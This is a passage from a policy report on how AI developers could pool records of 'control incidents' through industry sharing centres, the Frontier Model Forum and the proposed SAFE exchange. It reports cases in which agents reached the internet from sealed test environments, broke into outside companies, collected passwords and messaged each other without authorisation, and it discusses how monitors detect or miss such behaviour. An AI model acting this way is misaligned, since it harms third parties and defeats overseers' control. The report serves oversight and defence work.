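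| Action sequence | An agent cannot complete or abandon its task, then breaks into a third party's machine | Other developers | Search their own transcripts, or test their own models in a similar situation |

Existing feeds can carry the accounts and traces, because STIX can already describe a user account, a file or a domain. These records mainly help actual and potential victims. Credentials need more care than file hashes, since anyone who receives a working password can use it. A developer would normally tell only the company that issued the password.

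Knowing which model was involved is of little use to a rival developer, which runs its own models. Customers need to know the model's instructions, tools and safeguards as well as its name, because the same model can behave differently when these change. For example, a model that causes an incident in a cybersecurity test with some safeguards off might not do so in the released product.

A rival developer most needs the task context and the sequence of actions. The pattern that Anthropic searched for in July, an agent reaching the internet from a supposedly sealed environment, would have fit on one line of a shared record. A fuller record would add what the agent was trying to do when it crossed the limit, the steps it took, and the point at which a monitor could have caught it. Each addition also exposes more about the developer that shares it.

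Each company still has to translate a shared pattern for its own systems, because two developers rarely give their agents the same tools or keep logs in the same format. A detection rule that names one company's internal command will match nothing at another. A more general description, such as "the agent contacts an outside address from an environment with no authorised internet access", applies to both. STIX can store that description as text, but a firewall can't act on it, so each company has to write its own rule to detect the behaviour.

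### Behaviour that varies between runs

The recipient may also be unable to confirm what the record describes. If the rival bank doubts that a file is malicious, it can run the file on an isolated computer and will often see it contact the same address. But an agent given the same task again may do something else. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and one different choice early on can lead to a completely different series of actions. Web pages and messages from other agents also change between runs.

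Suppose a model breaks its limits in one run out of a thousand. An investigator who repeats the task 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The investigator would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failure to reproduce the incident is therefore weak evidence that the original report was wrong.

Kyriakos Lambros of the security vendor Zenity argued at a workshop held by NIST (2026) that investigations fail without a "reproducibility envelope captured before the incident". Zenity has a commercial interest in AI agent security, but he is right about the timing, because nobody can recover unsaved settings or network responses after a test has ended. A useful record would include the exact model version and its settings, the full instructions, the agent's tools and permissions, and every action with the response it received. An investigator could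 then restart the agent many times from just before it crossed the limit and count how often it crosses it again.

Only the developer, or an evaluator it trusts, can repeat an incident that involved an unreleased model. A rival could still recreate the situation with its own model, and would learn more about its own risk that way than by repeating the original incident.

Even a complete log leaves the agent's reasons uncertain. Guidance from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, lists "unobservable decision rationales" as one thing existing incident-response frameworks handle poorly. Many models write out their reasoning, but Anthropic had to correct its July account after relying too heavily on such text. A shared record should therefore separate what the agent did from any explanation of why.

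### Ten million sessions

Once a developer has turned a behaviour pattern into a rule, it has to run the rule on ordinary work, where rogue behaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million sessions (single runs on a task), of which 100 are rogue. Suppose also that the rule catches 99% of the rogue sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others.

The indicator finds 99 of the 100 rogue sessions. But it also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 legitimate sessions, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. Checking these false alerts at ten minutes each would take one analyst about 42 working weeks. If the company blocked every match automatically, it would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate sessions.

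If the company adds a second, independent rule of equal quality and requires both to match, the second rule matches 99% of the 99 rogue sessions and 0.1% of the 10,000 false alarms. That leaves about 98 true alerts and 10 false ones. The company misses one more rogue session, but more than 90% of its alerts are now correct.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before any match, the odds that a session is rogue are 1 to 99,999. A match multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 99% / 0.1%, or 990. One match therefore raises them to about 1 to 101, and a second independent match raises them to nearly 10 to 1.

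This result holds only if the two rules are independent. Innocent sessions that trigger the first rule must be no more likely than other innocent sessions to trigger the second, and rogue sessions that the first rule misses must be no more likely than other rogue sessions to be missed by the second. Real rules often are not independent. For example, one rule might flag unusual network connections and the other might flag searches through stored passwords, but an authorised security test involves both. If a tenth of the first rule's false alarms also trigger the second, 1,000 false alerts remain instead of 10, even though each rule is as accurate as before when the company tests it separately.

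Rules can also share an origin. Li and colleagues found that 93% of the addresses in one password-guessing feed also appeared in another, so a match in both would have been much weaker confirmation than it seemed. Two developers' rules could overlap in the same way if both came from the same incident report. Similarly, an AI model that reviews a transcript twice under different instructions may overlook the same thing both times.

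The odds can be worse in a real search than in the example. Anthropic's widened search found four serious incidents, one for every 2.3 million transcripts that the automated first pass flagged.

So few cases also make it hard to know how reliably a rule catches rogue sessions. If a rule caught all four of Anthropic's incidents, its true catch rate could still plausibly be as low as 47%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show at the same level that a rule catches at least 99% of rogue sessions, a developer would need to test it on about 300 separate cases without a miss. No developer has disclosed nearly that many serious incidents. Rivals that pooled their records could test their rules on more cases than any of them has alone, if the cases were similar enough to count as the same behaviour.

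## Industry sharing centres and how they get rivals to contribute

In many American industries, companies pool records through a sharing centre. Its staff collect reports from member firms, remove the sender's name, compare each report with earlier ones and circulate a warning. Members also talk directly in the centre's chat rooms and on its calls.

### From a presidential directive to FS-ISAC

In May 1998, President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting power, banking, telecommunications and other critical infrastructure from attack. His administration needed help from the private companies that ran much of this infrastructure, but it wanted to avoid new regulation. *The Clinton Administration's Policy on Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1998) therefore proposed a private "information sharing and analysis center", which industry would design and which would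 have no regulatory or police role. The White House suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model because the agency has technical expertise and exchanges a lot of information with people outside the federal government. The White House also ordered studies of the likely obstacles to sharing, including legal liability and the protection of trade secrets.

The white paper described a single centre, but each industry formed its own. Financial firms set up FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, in 1999. According to NSTAC, a committee that advised the president on telecommunications security, a government office that already coordinated telecommunications companies became their centre in early 2000. Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001) reported that nineteen information technology companies announced a fourth centre in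 January 2001. That June, the Congressional Research Service (2001) still listed companies' willingness to share information with the government among the policy's unresolved issues.

### One report's route through a centre

The bank whose clerk opened the fake invoice could send its evidence to FS-ISAC instead of directly to a rival. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, the centre must already have vetted the bank, and the bank must have signed a membership agreement. The rules let the bank's security staff submit the file hash, the internet address and the log entry through the centre's intelligence application, by chat or by email.

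Software confirms that the sender is a member, extracts the indicators and checks them against earlier reports and outside data services. Analysts also assess the submission and might find that another bank received the same email a week earlier, which neither bank could have known alone. FS-ISAC then publishes an alert without the submitting bank's name, unless the bank agrees to be named. The centre's analysts know who sent the report, so they can go back with questions. Members that pay for an automated feed receive the indicators in a form their software can load.

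The alert carries a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which shows how far recipients may pass the information on. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard, and US federal agencies also use it, as the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) explains. The table gives the definitions from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, with examples from the bank's case.

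| Label | Who may have the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it, such as those present at a meeting | How the email got past the bank's filter, told to five people on a call |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The log entry, which shows how the bank's computers are set up |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | The hash and address, which a security company may pass to the banks it protects |
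| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A description of the fake-invoice method for all financial firms |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public warning about fake invoices |

The source chooses the label and can add restrictions, and a recipient must ask the source before sharing more widely than these allow. FS-ISAC treats unlabelled information as AMBER. Its version of AMBER lets a bank share the information with service providers that are contractually bound to keep it confidential. FS-ISAC also still uses WHITE, an older name for CLEAR.

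A label can't stop anyone from forwarding an alert, but FS-ISAC's membership rules make the labels binding, even on firms that have left. TLP restricts who may have the information, but a rival's head of security who takes part in a RED conversation still learns that the bank's filter failed.

Other rules protect the bank from its regulator. FS-ISAC keeps regulators out of its channels, except for approved staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own systems. It passes nothing to government partners without the source's permission, although a court can order disclosure. To comply with antitrust law, FS-ISAC forbids members to discuss prices, sales or business plans, and it lets nobody use the centre to recommend boycotting a supplier. Under similar rules, AI developers could have warned each other about the fault in Irregular's test environments, but they could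 not have used the centre to agree to stop using Irregular.

### Fees, vetting and personal trust

FS-ISAC charges its members fees that vary with the services they receive. The fees pay for analysts, and vetting keeps out impostors, but submission is voluntary at every level of membership. FS-ISAC gives active members some status by considering a volunteer's record of sharing when it chooses the committees that set the industry's threat level. It counts only information connected to a firm's own experience as a submission, so a member can't earn credit by forwarding news articles.

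Research and education institutions rely more on personal trust. Their centre, REN-ISAC, asks its members to vet nominees, and its most sensitive group requires members to vouch for a newcomer. REN-ISAC's *Membership Guide* (2025) explains that personal knowledge can establish trust without costly background checks. An analyst who knows the person reading a report can judge whether they will keep it confidential, and expects help in return.

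This gets harder as a group grows. Six people can all get to know each other because they form only 15 pairs, but a thousand people form 499,500. Vouching also can't bring in institutions whose staff nobody in the group knows. REN-ISAC therefore divides its members into communities with different entry requirements. Outside affiliates receive GREEN information by default, most members receive AMBER, and a small group called XSec receives RED. The university is formally the member, but the individuals in each community do the sharing and may not be free to tell their employer everything they learn.

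### The Cyber Threat Alliance's daily minimum

The Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of competing security companies, requires its members to contribute threat intelligence. Each member sees different attacks because it protects different customers. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec formed the alliance informally in 2014. It became a formal organisation in February 2017, when Cisco and Check Point joined as founding members. According to Palo Alto Networks, representatives of the founding companies worked through governance models and legal frameworks before it began.

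Every member of the Alliance must connect to a common platform and meet a minimum sharing requirement, according to the ISAO Standards Organization, which keeps a directory of sharing groups. In Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone*, a member of the Alliance's board writes that it allows neither free riders nor "pay-to-play", so a firm cannot pay instead of sharing.

Michael Daniel, the Alliance's president, explained the scoring in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). Each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An indicator new to the platform earned five points, and each piece of context, such as the group behind the attack or the industry it targeted, earned ten. A member could therefore meet the minimum with 2,000 new indicators and no context, 667 with one piece of context each, or 286 with three pieces each.

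The scoring gave members a reason to explain what they shared. The Hans India (2017) reported that the Alliance also planned to give members more access based on the value and volume of their contributions. Daniel expected the formula to change as the Alliance learned what members found useful, so the current values may differ.

This formula rewarded new, detailed information but did not measure whether the information had stopped an attack. New file hashes, at least, are easy to produce, so a large security company could probably meet the minimum automatically with hashes that no other member would ever encounter.

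The Alliance's members also give up less than banks do, because much of what they share describes attacks on their customers and reveals little about how well they protect their own offices. Daniel argued that they should compete on how they analyse data and use it in their products, since no company has a complete collection. A developer that reports a control incident is more like a bank, because it is disclosing its own failure.

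### The C2 ISAC

In May 2026, eight competing American communications companies founded the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (C2 ISAC). AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) lists the founders as Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile, Comcast, Charter, Cox, Zayo and Lumen. The head of information security at each company sits on the board. The centre planned to start work in June under Valerie Moon, a former CISA and FBI official.

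The industry already had a centre, a government office that dates from 1984, took on that role in 2000 and is now part of CISA. T-Mobile's chief security officer, Mark Clancy, told Cybersecurity Dive that this arrangement had made some companies hesitant to share sensitive data. He said companies review and debate more before they post anything when public bodies are present, but could be "a little more raw and early" in a private group. The UK government's *Cyber threat intelligence information sharing guide* points out that information may have lost its value if it arrives too late.

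According to Clancy, companies had withheld reports of activity that seemed minor but later proved to be part of larger operations. The need for direct contact became clearer as they responded to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telecommunications networks. MeriTalk also reports that the new centre comes as federal support for information sharing is waning.

The founders have kept their ties to the government. They remain members of the older centre, which will continue to handle physical hazards, and they plan to pass useful findings to the authorities after discussing them privately, which allows for a more considered report.

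Clancy says the government's presence inhibited companies more than the presence of competitors did. He speaks for one founder, and the companies may also prefer less scrutiny. Still, the AI-ISAC proposed in the *2025 AI Action Plan* would operate under the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, so it might discourage candour in the same way.

The C2 ISAC's small size helps its members know each other but also limits what they can see. Clancy said the centre would not be fully effective until it admitted more companies, and it had no timetable for doing so.

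### Evidence that centres reduce harm

Comparing members' losses with those of similar firms outside a centre, or with their own losses before they joined, could still mislead. Firms that join probably already take security more seriously, which would make the centre look more effective than it is. But the centre's warnings may also lead members to notice more break-ins, which would make them look less safe.

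The figures that centres publish usually measure activity. Dark Reading's *Cyber Threat Alliance Extends Membership to 6+ Leading Cybersecurity Companies*, a press release, reports that the Alliance's members had shared more than 280 million indicators, at about 350,000 to 400,000 a day. They had also shared more than 675 research reports with each other, generally 24 to 72 hours before publication. The advance notice is the more informative figure, because a company can use that time to add protection to its products before attackers read the report. The release quotes an unnamed member who calls the Alliance the "most valuable" one it belongs to, but it gives no figure for how many attacks the advance notice stopped.

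Some testimony describes how sharing could reduce harm. T-Mobile found signs of SIM boxes, devices that send spam calls and messages through mobile networks, and told other companies how to recognise them. Clancy told Cybersecurity Dive that this helped the others find and block SIM boxes on their own networks. There is good reason to believe that sharing helped, because a box may sit on one company's network and its control server on another's, so neither company can see the whole operation. However, Clancy gave no figures for spam before and after, and companies used direct contacts as well as the existing centre, so the centre's own contribution is unclear.

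Daniel's example is WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017 and demanded payment. Investigators spent the first few days searching for the emails they assumed had spread it. When the Alliance brought its members' analysts together, they quickly established that none of them had seen any such emails. One company that finds no emails may have looked in the wrong place, but if several companies with different customers find none, the theory is probably wrong. Here too the evidence comes from the Alliance's president, who did not estimate how much damage the discovery prevented.

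Daniel later made a broader case for sharing in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (2025), which asserts that "we already know that sharing makes companies more competitive". He gives plausible reasons, such as relationships that exist before a crisis, but does not compare companies that share with companies that do not. He also advises firms to decide how they will measure the value of sharing.

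After recent cuts in federal funding, MS-ISAC, which serves state and local governments, began charging for membership. This created an opportunity for a better test, because a researcher could compare break-ins at governments that left with those at similar governments that stayed. The Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, instead examined its own sources of intelligence in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. It concluded that the cuts had a minimal effect on the sources' quality, and in some respects a positive one. That is the Center's judgement of intelligence it now charges for, and it does not show whether members are safer.

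The case for premise 2, that pooling reduced harm, therefore depends on plausible mechanisms and individual examples. These make it likely that centres sometimes help, but they cannot establish how often, or whether the benefit exceeds the cost.

### Members who only listen

Sharing centres allow passive membership, but good figures on it are scarce. FS-ISAC has a category for US institutions with less than $1 billion in assets that choose to receive only critical warnings and do not use the members' platforms. A small credit union may have nothing to report that a large bank has not already seen, but it can still block a fake invoice it has been warned about, without taking anything away from anyone else. Passive membership becomes a problem when firms with useful information keep it to themselves and leave others to bear the exposure that comes with sharing.

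One company's dominance of the government's Automated Indicator Sharing feed is the closest thing to a measurement. It shows how concentrated contributions can be, but not how many of the other participants withheld something useful. *Sharing Is Caring*, a review that examined about a million entries from open MISP feeds, describes the production of shared intelligence as small in scale, secretive and dominated by specialised firms. Clancy says that even regular contributors can withhold what matters most, so a count of active members may overstate how open they are.

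Members can also be passive about using warnings. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* claims that members of ISACs often take days or weeks to act on intelligence, if they act at all. The company helped found the Alliance as an alternative, so it has an interest in the comparison. The Alliance's design addresses the delay. In 2017, each member kept a copy of the shared database that updated every five minutes by default, though members still had to build the data into their own products.

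### A centre with six members

If six frontier developers formed a centre, removing the sender's name from a report would protect the sender much less than it protects a bank, which can hide among many similar institutions. Each recipient would know that the report came from one of the five other companies, and a detail about the agent's tools or the test's supplier might reveal which one. The centre's analysts would also have few earlier reports to compare with a new one.

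A member that doesn't report incidents would do more damage in such a small group. Thieves send the same email to many banks, so if one bank doesn't report it, another probably will. But if a developer's agent breaks out of a private test, that developer may be the only one with the transcripts.

Personal trust, in contrast, would work better with only six companies. Each company's security chief could know the other five and speak under TLP:RED, and the companies could easily afford a small neutral staff. They could also adopt, with little change, the C2 ISAC's practice of holding the first conversation in private. They would need to take particular care with antitrust rules, because meetings among six companies that dominate a market attract more suspicion than meetings among hundreds of banks.

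A daily reporting quota would not work. Anthropic's search of its transcripts showed that serious incidents are rare, so a developer might have nothing to report for months. A points system would encourage it to report trivial events instead, and would give the most credit to the company whose agents misbehaved most.

The centre could instead require each member to search its own records when another reports an incident, and to answer by a fixed date even if it finds nothing. Every developer can do this, and a set of negative answers can be informative, as it was with WannaCry. Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins more than eight weeks after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. Under this rule, Google would have had to search for similar cases when OpenAI made its announcement and report the result by the fixed date.

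The rule would be harder to check than the Alliance's. A platform can count indicators automatically, but a centre that cannot read its members' transcripts cannot tell how carefully they searched. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident even though the company was looking for that kind of case. A member would therefore have to describe how it searched as well as what it found, and perhaps let an outside evaluator repeat part of the search.

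## Sharing arrangements among AI developers

Six frontier developers already belong to something close to such a centre, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. Four of them are the companies whose agents broke into outside organisations in 2026.

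### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up trusted ways of sharing safety information, and the agreement took 20 months to reach. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year defining what firms could share and arranging legal protections. The Forum also tested briefings on material members had already published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum alerted researchers at the other firms, and it did the same with OpenAI's threat intelligence reports.

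The agreement is voluntary and covers only members. It allows them to share but sets no minimum, unlike the Cyber Threat Alliance's daily points target. Whatever they share must belong to one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, and the poisoning of training data.
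- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share details of the people responsible, their methods, and ordinary indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

Model autonomy comes closest to rogue AI, but it is an ability, not an event. If a test showed that a new model could break out of a sandbox, a member could share that result as a capability of concern. The fault in Irregular's test environments is harder to classify because it was a mistake in a supplier's set-up, not a weakness in a model, an attack on a model or a new ability. A member could argue that an agent's tendency to exceed its task compromises the model's "intended functionality" and so is a vulnerability, but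 all the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are things an outsider does to a model.

The agreement deliberately covers only a short list of risks. The Frontier Model Forum argues in its May 2026 brief that this brings together the teams that build defences against those risks and spares them irrelevant reports. But a member with an unusual incident may lose time asking its lawyers whether the agreement covers it.

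### Nine permitted uses

The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of a report, all for safety or security. The table applies each use to a hypothetical report that a member's agent reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed.

| Permitted use | What a recipient could do with the report |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Watch for the outside addresses that the agent contacted |
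| Monitoring and detection systems | Write a rule that flags any agent online from a sealed environment |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own test environments for the same open connection |
| Incident response | Prepare a procedure for cutting off an agent that gets out |
| Model evaluations | Recreate the situation and record what its own model does |
| Safe development of models | Create training examples in which a model stops when it finds an unexpected connection |
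| Safeguards | Probably nothing, because this use concerns defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Study why agents cross such limits |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal rules on when a test may start |

These uses suit a control incident better than the three categories do. A member that received the report could search its records, fix its test environments and retrain its model, which is most of what Anthropic needed to do after reading OpenAI's announcement in July. It would not be allowed to use the report to make a product more capable, although outsiders would find this limit hard to enforce.

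### The first year's results

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or cybersecurity that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

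Those are the Forum's own claims, and an outsider cannot check them from either document, because neither says how many reports were shared, how many firms contributed, or what any firm changed as a result. The Forum could publish a yearly count without identifying anyone. Neither document mentions a case in which a member's own agent acted without instruction, but both came out before the July breach.

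The summer's incidents are a partial test of the agreement, which was more than a year old when Gemini entered three companies in May 2026. But Anthropic, another signatory, says it searched its records because of OpenAI's public announcement in July, which it could have read without belonging to the Forum.

The Forum intends to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants its channel to work alongside any system for reporting incidents to governments. Both would help defend against rogue AI, because a developer outside the group of six can have the same faulty supplier as one inside it.

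### Rivals that copy models

In April 2026, members of the Forum exchanged information about rivals that copy their models' outputs. In this practice, which the industry calls adversarial distillation, a company puts a very large number of questions to a leading model, in breach of the provider's terms, and trains its own model on the answers. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the copy acquires the original's capabilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If its makers release it openly, anyone can use it to attack computer systems.

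Google and OpenAI each raised the problem in documents dated 12 February, and Anthropic followed on 23 February. The rivals began this exchange within about two months, compared with the 20 months they had needed to sign the original agreement.

A shared commercial interest is probably part of the explanation. Every developer loses sales when someone sells a cheap copy of its model, and the company doing the copying is usually outside the Forum, so members have a common opponent. A report also reveals little that could embarrass the sender. It might list the accounts that sent the questions, the addresses they came from, and the pattern of the questions, but it doesn't require anyone to admit that an agent escaped.

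But the speed has other possible causes. By April 2026 the Forum already had legal and technical systems in place. Building them had delayed the first agreement, but once built they would have made an exchange on any subject faster. Evidence of copying is also easy to share, because accounts and internet addresses are ordinary indicators that each firm can look up in its own logs. Developers also have a safety reason to care about copies without safeguards, even if the copies would not lose them money.

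Meserole's testimony contains one hint that the commercial motive was strong. He asked the government to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. If members went ahead in April while still unsure of the law, they must have wanted this exchange enough to accept some legal risk. A fairer comparison would be a control incident reported through the same channel, now that the systems exist. The law and the technology would be just as ready, but the sender would be reporting its own failure. If members still took months to share such reports, commercial interest would be the best remaining explanation for the difference.

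### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A rival proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), directly targets agents that exceed their limits. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which about two dozen organisations formed at Nvidia's initiative on 27 July 2026, less than a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had breached Hugging Face. By 4 August, when the alliance proposed SAFE, it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known incident, led the drafting with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat.

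Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal that would require members to report any case in which an AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation, or breaches confidential information. Members would also have to report certain near misses, and any system that continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would have to preserve evidence including the prompts, the agent's actions, its tools, and the permissions and credentials it held, which is most of what an investigator would need to run the incident again.

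The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable" and that an agent's belief that its target was simulated does not excuse its operator from reporting. This rule would have settled an issue that troubled Anthropic, whose models had attacked real companies while apparently treating them as part of an exercise. The rule also lets a developer report before ruling out a hidden instruction, because SAFE's criteria depend mainly on what the system did.

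Those criteria leave a gap for incidents that stay within the developer's company. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other unauthorised messages in May, two months before they reached Hugging Face, when nobody outside the company had yet been harmed. Whether this would have been reported to SAFE depends on which near misses the final rules include. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part of the scheme. He told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, but that other organisations with similar systems need to know about the behaviour. He also pointed out that such a failure often has no patch and no signature to match, so the usual channels for reporting software flaws do not suit it.

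#### SAFE's deadlines

The draft sets a separate deadline for each step. The table applies these deadlines to Anthropic's case and assumes that they run from Friday 24 July 2026, when the company identified three incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour deadline, and Axios reported the others.

| Step | Deadline in the draft | Date due | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify those affected | As soon as possible, and within 72 hours for customers whose data may be exposed | 27 July | Notified them on 27 July, but had still not reached one of them by 30 July |
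| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 30 July | Published its findings on 30 July |
| Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate | 30 days | 23 August | Published on 30 July |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 22 October | Published a longer assessment on 9 September |

Anthropic roughly kept to this timetable without being a member. The deadlines would matter more for a company that wanted to delay reporting. But they start only when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't cover incidents it hasn't noticed. Anthropic didn't find a fourth incident, which dated from January, until August, and it would have broken no rule by not reporting it before then.

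Short deadlines can also produce wrong reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns against timelines that assume a firm has already found the root cause, and Anthropic's correction of its July account illustrates the danger. SAFE's steps partly avoid this danger because the first report can be confidential and the public one is only preliminary. Recipients would still have to remember that an early report may be wrong about why the agent acted as it did.

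#### What members would get back

Staff at the exchange would look for faults that recur across reports and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other organisations to reuse. Each company would then have less work to do in turning a general description into a rule for its own systems. Analysts who had reports from several of Irregular's customers could also have spotted their common supplier, even if the customers had never spoken to each other.

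SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from people in aviation so that the whole industry can learn from mistakes. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom* accepts the comparison but argues that SAFE lacks the independence that makes the aviation system work. NASA is a public body that neither regulates airlines nor competes with them, while SAFE's participants would be companies, with governments present only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, promises that no single vendor will control the findings. That deals with the risk of one dominant company, but the people reading a developer's confidential report might still work for an organisation built around that developer's suppliers and rivals.

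SAFE also has no safe harbour, meaning no legal protection for a company that volunteers damaging facts about itself. A developer that reported a break-in would create a document that the victim's lawyers could try to obtain. The alliance is relying instead on the existing habit of sharing in cybersecurity. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share.

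However, the companies with the most to report had not joined. In October 2026, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) listed Microsoft among the members but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, the only developers that have acknowledged break-ins by their agents. Many of the other members, such as Visa, Capital One and BlackRock, would mostly receive warnings. They could learn a good deal from SAFE, but only if other companies supplied the reports.

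The four may be absent for reasons other than a wish for secrecy. The alliance promotes open models, which anyone can download and run, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told an audience in Prague that the company wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" on regulation. A developer that sells access to closed models might see the alliance as a competitor's campaign. But OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance, according to Tech.eu, so they did not object to all of its aims. Weatherford did not explain OpenAI's absence. He said that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval, and conceded that some firms would always ask whether sharing was in their interest.

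SAFE seems to have made little progress since August. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented it as a draft open for comment. That month the alliance came under the Linux Foundation's control. In December, Nvidia announced tools for assessing the risks of AI models that it had developed with Microsoft and other alliance members. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes the tools in detail but does not mention SAFE. The proposal shows what an exchange for control incidents could look like, but it provides no evidence yet that firms would use one.

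### Reporting control incidents to the US government

A developer can already report a control incident to the US government. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) defines the term and lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The last three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

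None of those three headings refers to other developers. A rival would learn of an incident if it was a victim, if the government told it, or if the developer published the news. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to share details of control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public what they can as early as feasible. Existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, still apply.

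One advantage of this channel over a private exchange is that an agency receiving reports from several developers can see that they share a supplier or a fault, without any company having to show its report to a competitor. But the agency has to analyse the reports quickly and send out a warning, and the guidance is too new for there to be any record of agencies doing this.

Companies may also worry about who will see their reports. Meserole told Congress that the government should clarify how it treats sensitive information that companies volunteer, including when it might have to make that information public. He said that many developers already had their own voluntary channels with the government, and advised building on these instead of starting new ones. The Forum has an interest in that advice, since it runs one of the existing channels, but the advice is still sound because people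 are more likely to make an awkward call to someone they already know.

State law is of little help if companies don't report incidents voluntarily. LawAI, which studies the law of AI, found it unclear whether existing state laws would require a company to report an incident that caused limited financial loss and no physical injury. The duty to report depends on several disputed conditions, all of which must be met, so a company could spend weeks deciding whether it had to report.

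NIST is still working out what it should collect and how. On 2 November it published the findings of its May workshop, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing as an area for future work. MeriTalk reports that the agency also plans a group where organisations can compare lessons from AI incidents. A separate task group brings together developers and evaluators of highly capable agents, and its members commented on the October guidance. Developers might say more in that setting than in a formal report, although neither group is a warning system.

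### The planned AI-ISAC and the July alliance

The AI-ISAC recommended in the *2025 AI Action Plan* would instead warn operators of critical infrastructure about AI security threats, so its members would mostly be potential victims. IT-ISAC's case for using existing centres is strong for that purpose. FS-ISAC, for example, can warn a bank about criminals who use AI to write fake invoices, and it already has analysts, vetted members and confidentiality rules. A new centre would have to build all of this and would give the bank another feed to monitor.

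The same argument is weaker for rogue AI, because a control incident has no attacker and the evidence is in the developer's transcripts. The existing centres could still warn victims. If OpenAI found that its agents had collected passwords from a dozen banks, FS-ISAC could reach those banks within hours. Sharing lessons with other developers, such as what the agents were doing when they started collecting passwords, would require a group whose members train similar models.

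A US alliance launched in July 2026 addresses vulnerabilities that AI finds in software. Its work is relevant to rogue AI because an agent may discover an unknown flaw while escaping, as OpenAI's agents did. An alliance of this kind helps the vendor fix the software and protects everyone else who runs it. But patching the flaw does not address the fact that the agent used it without permission.

### GovAI's proposal for coordinated pausing

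Each of these arrangements leaves the recipient free to ignore a warning. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a scheme under which a warning would lead developers to pause work. If a developer's model fails its own tests for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses some of its research. The other developers receive notice and pause related work. They all study the capability, and a developer resumes work only once it has adequate safety measures.

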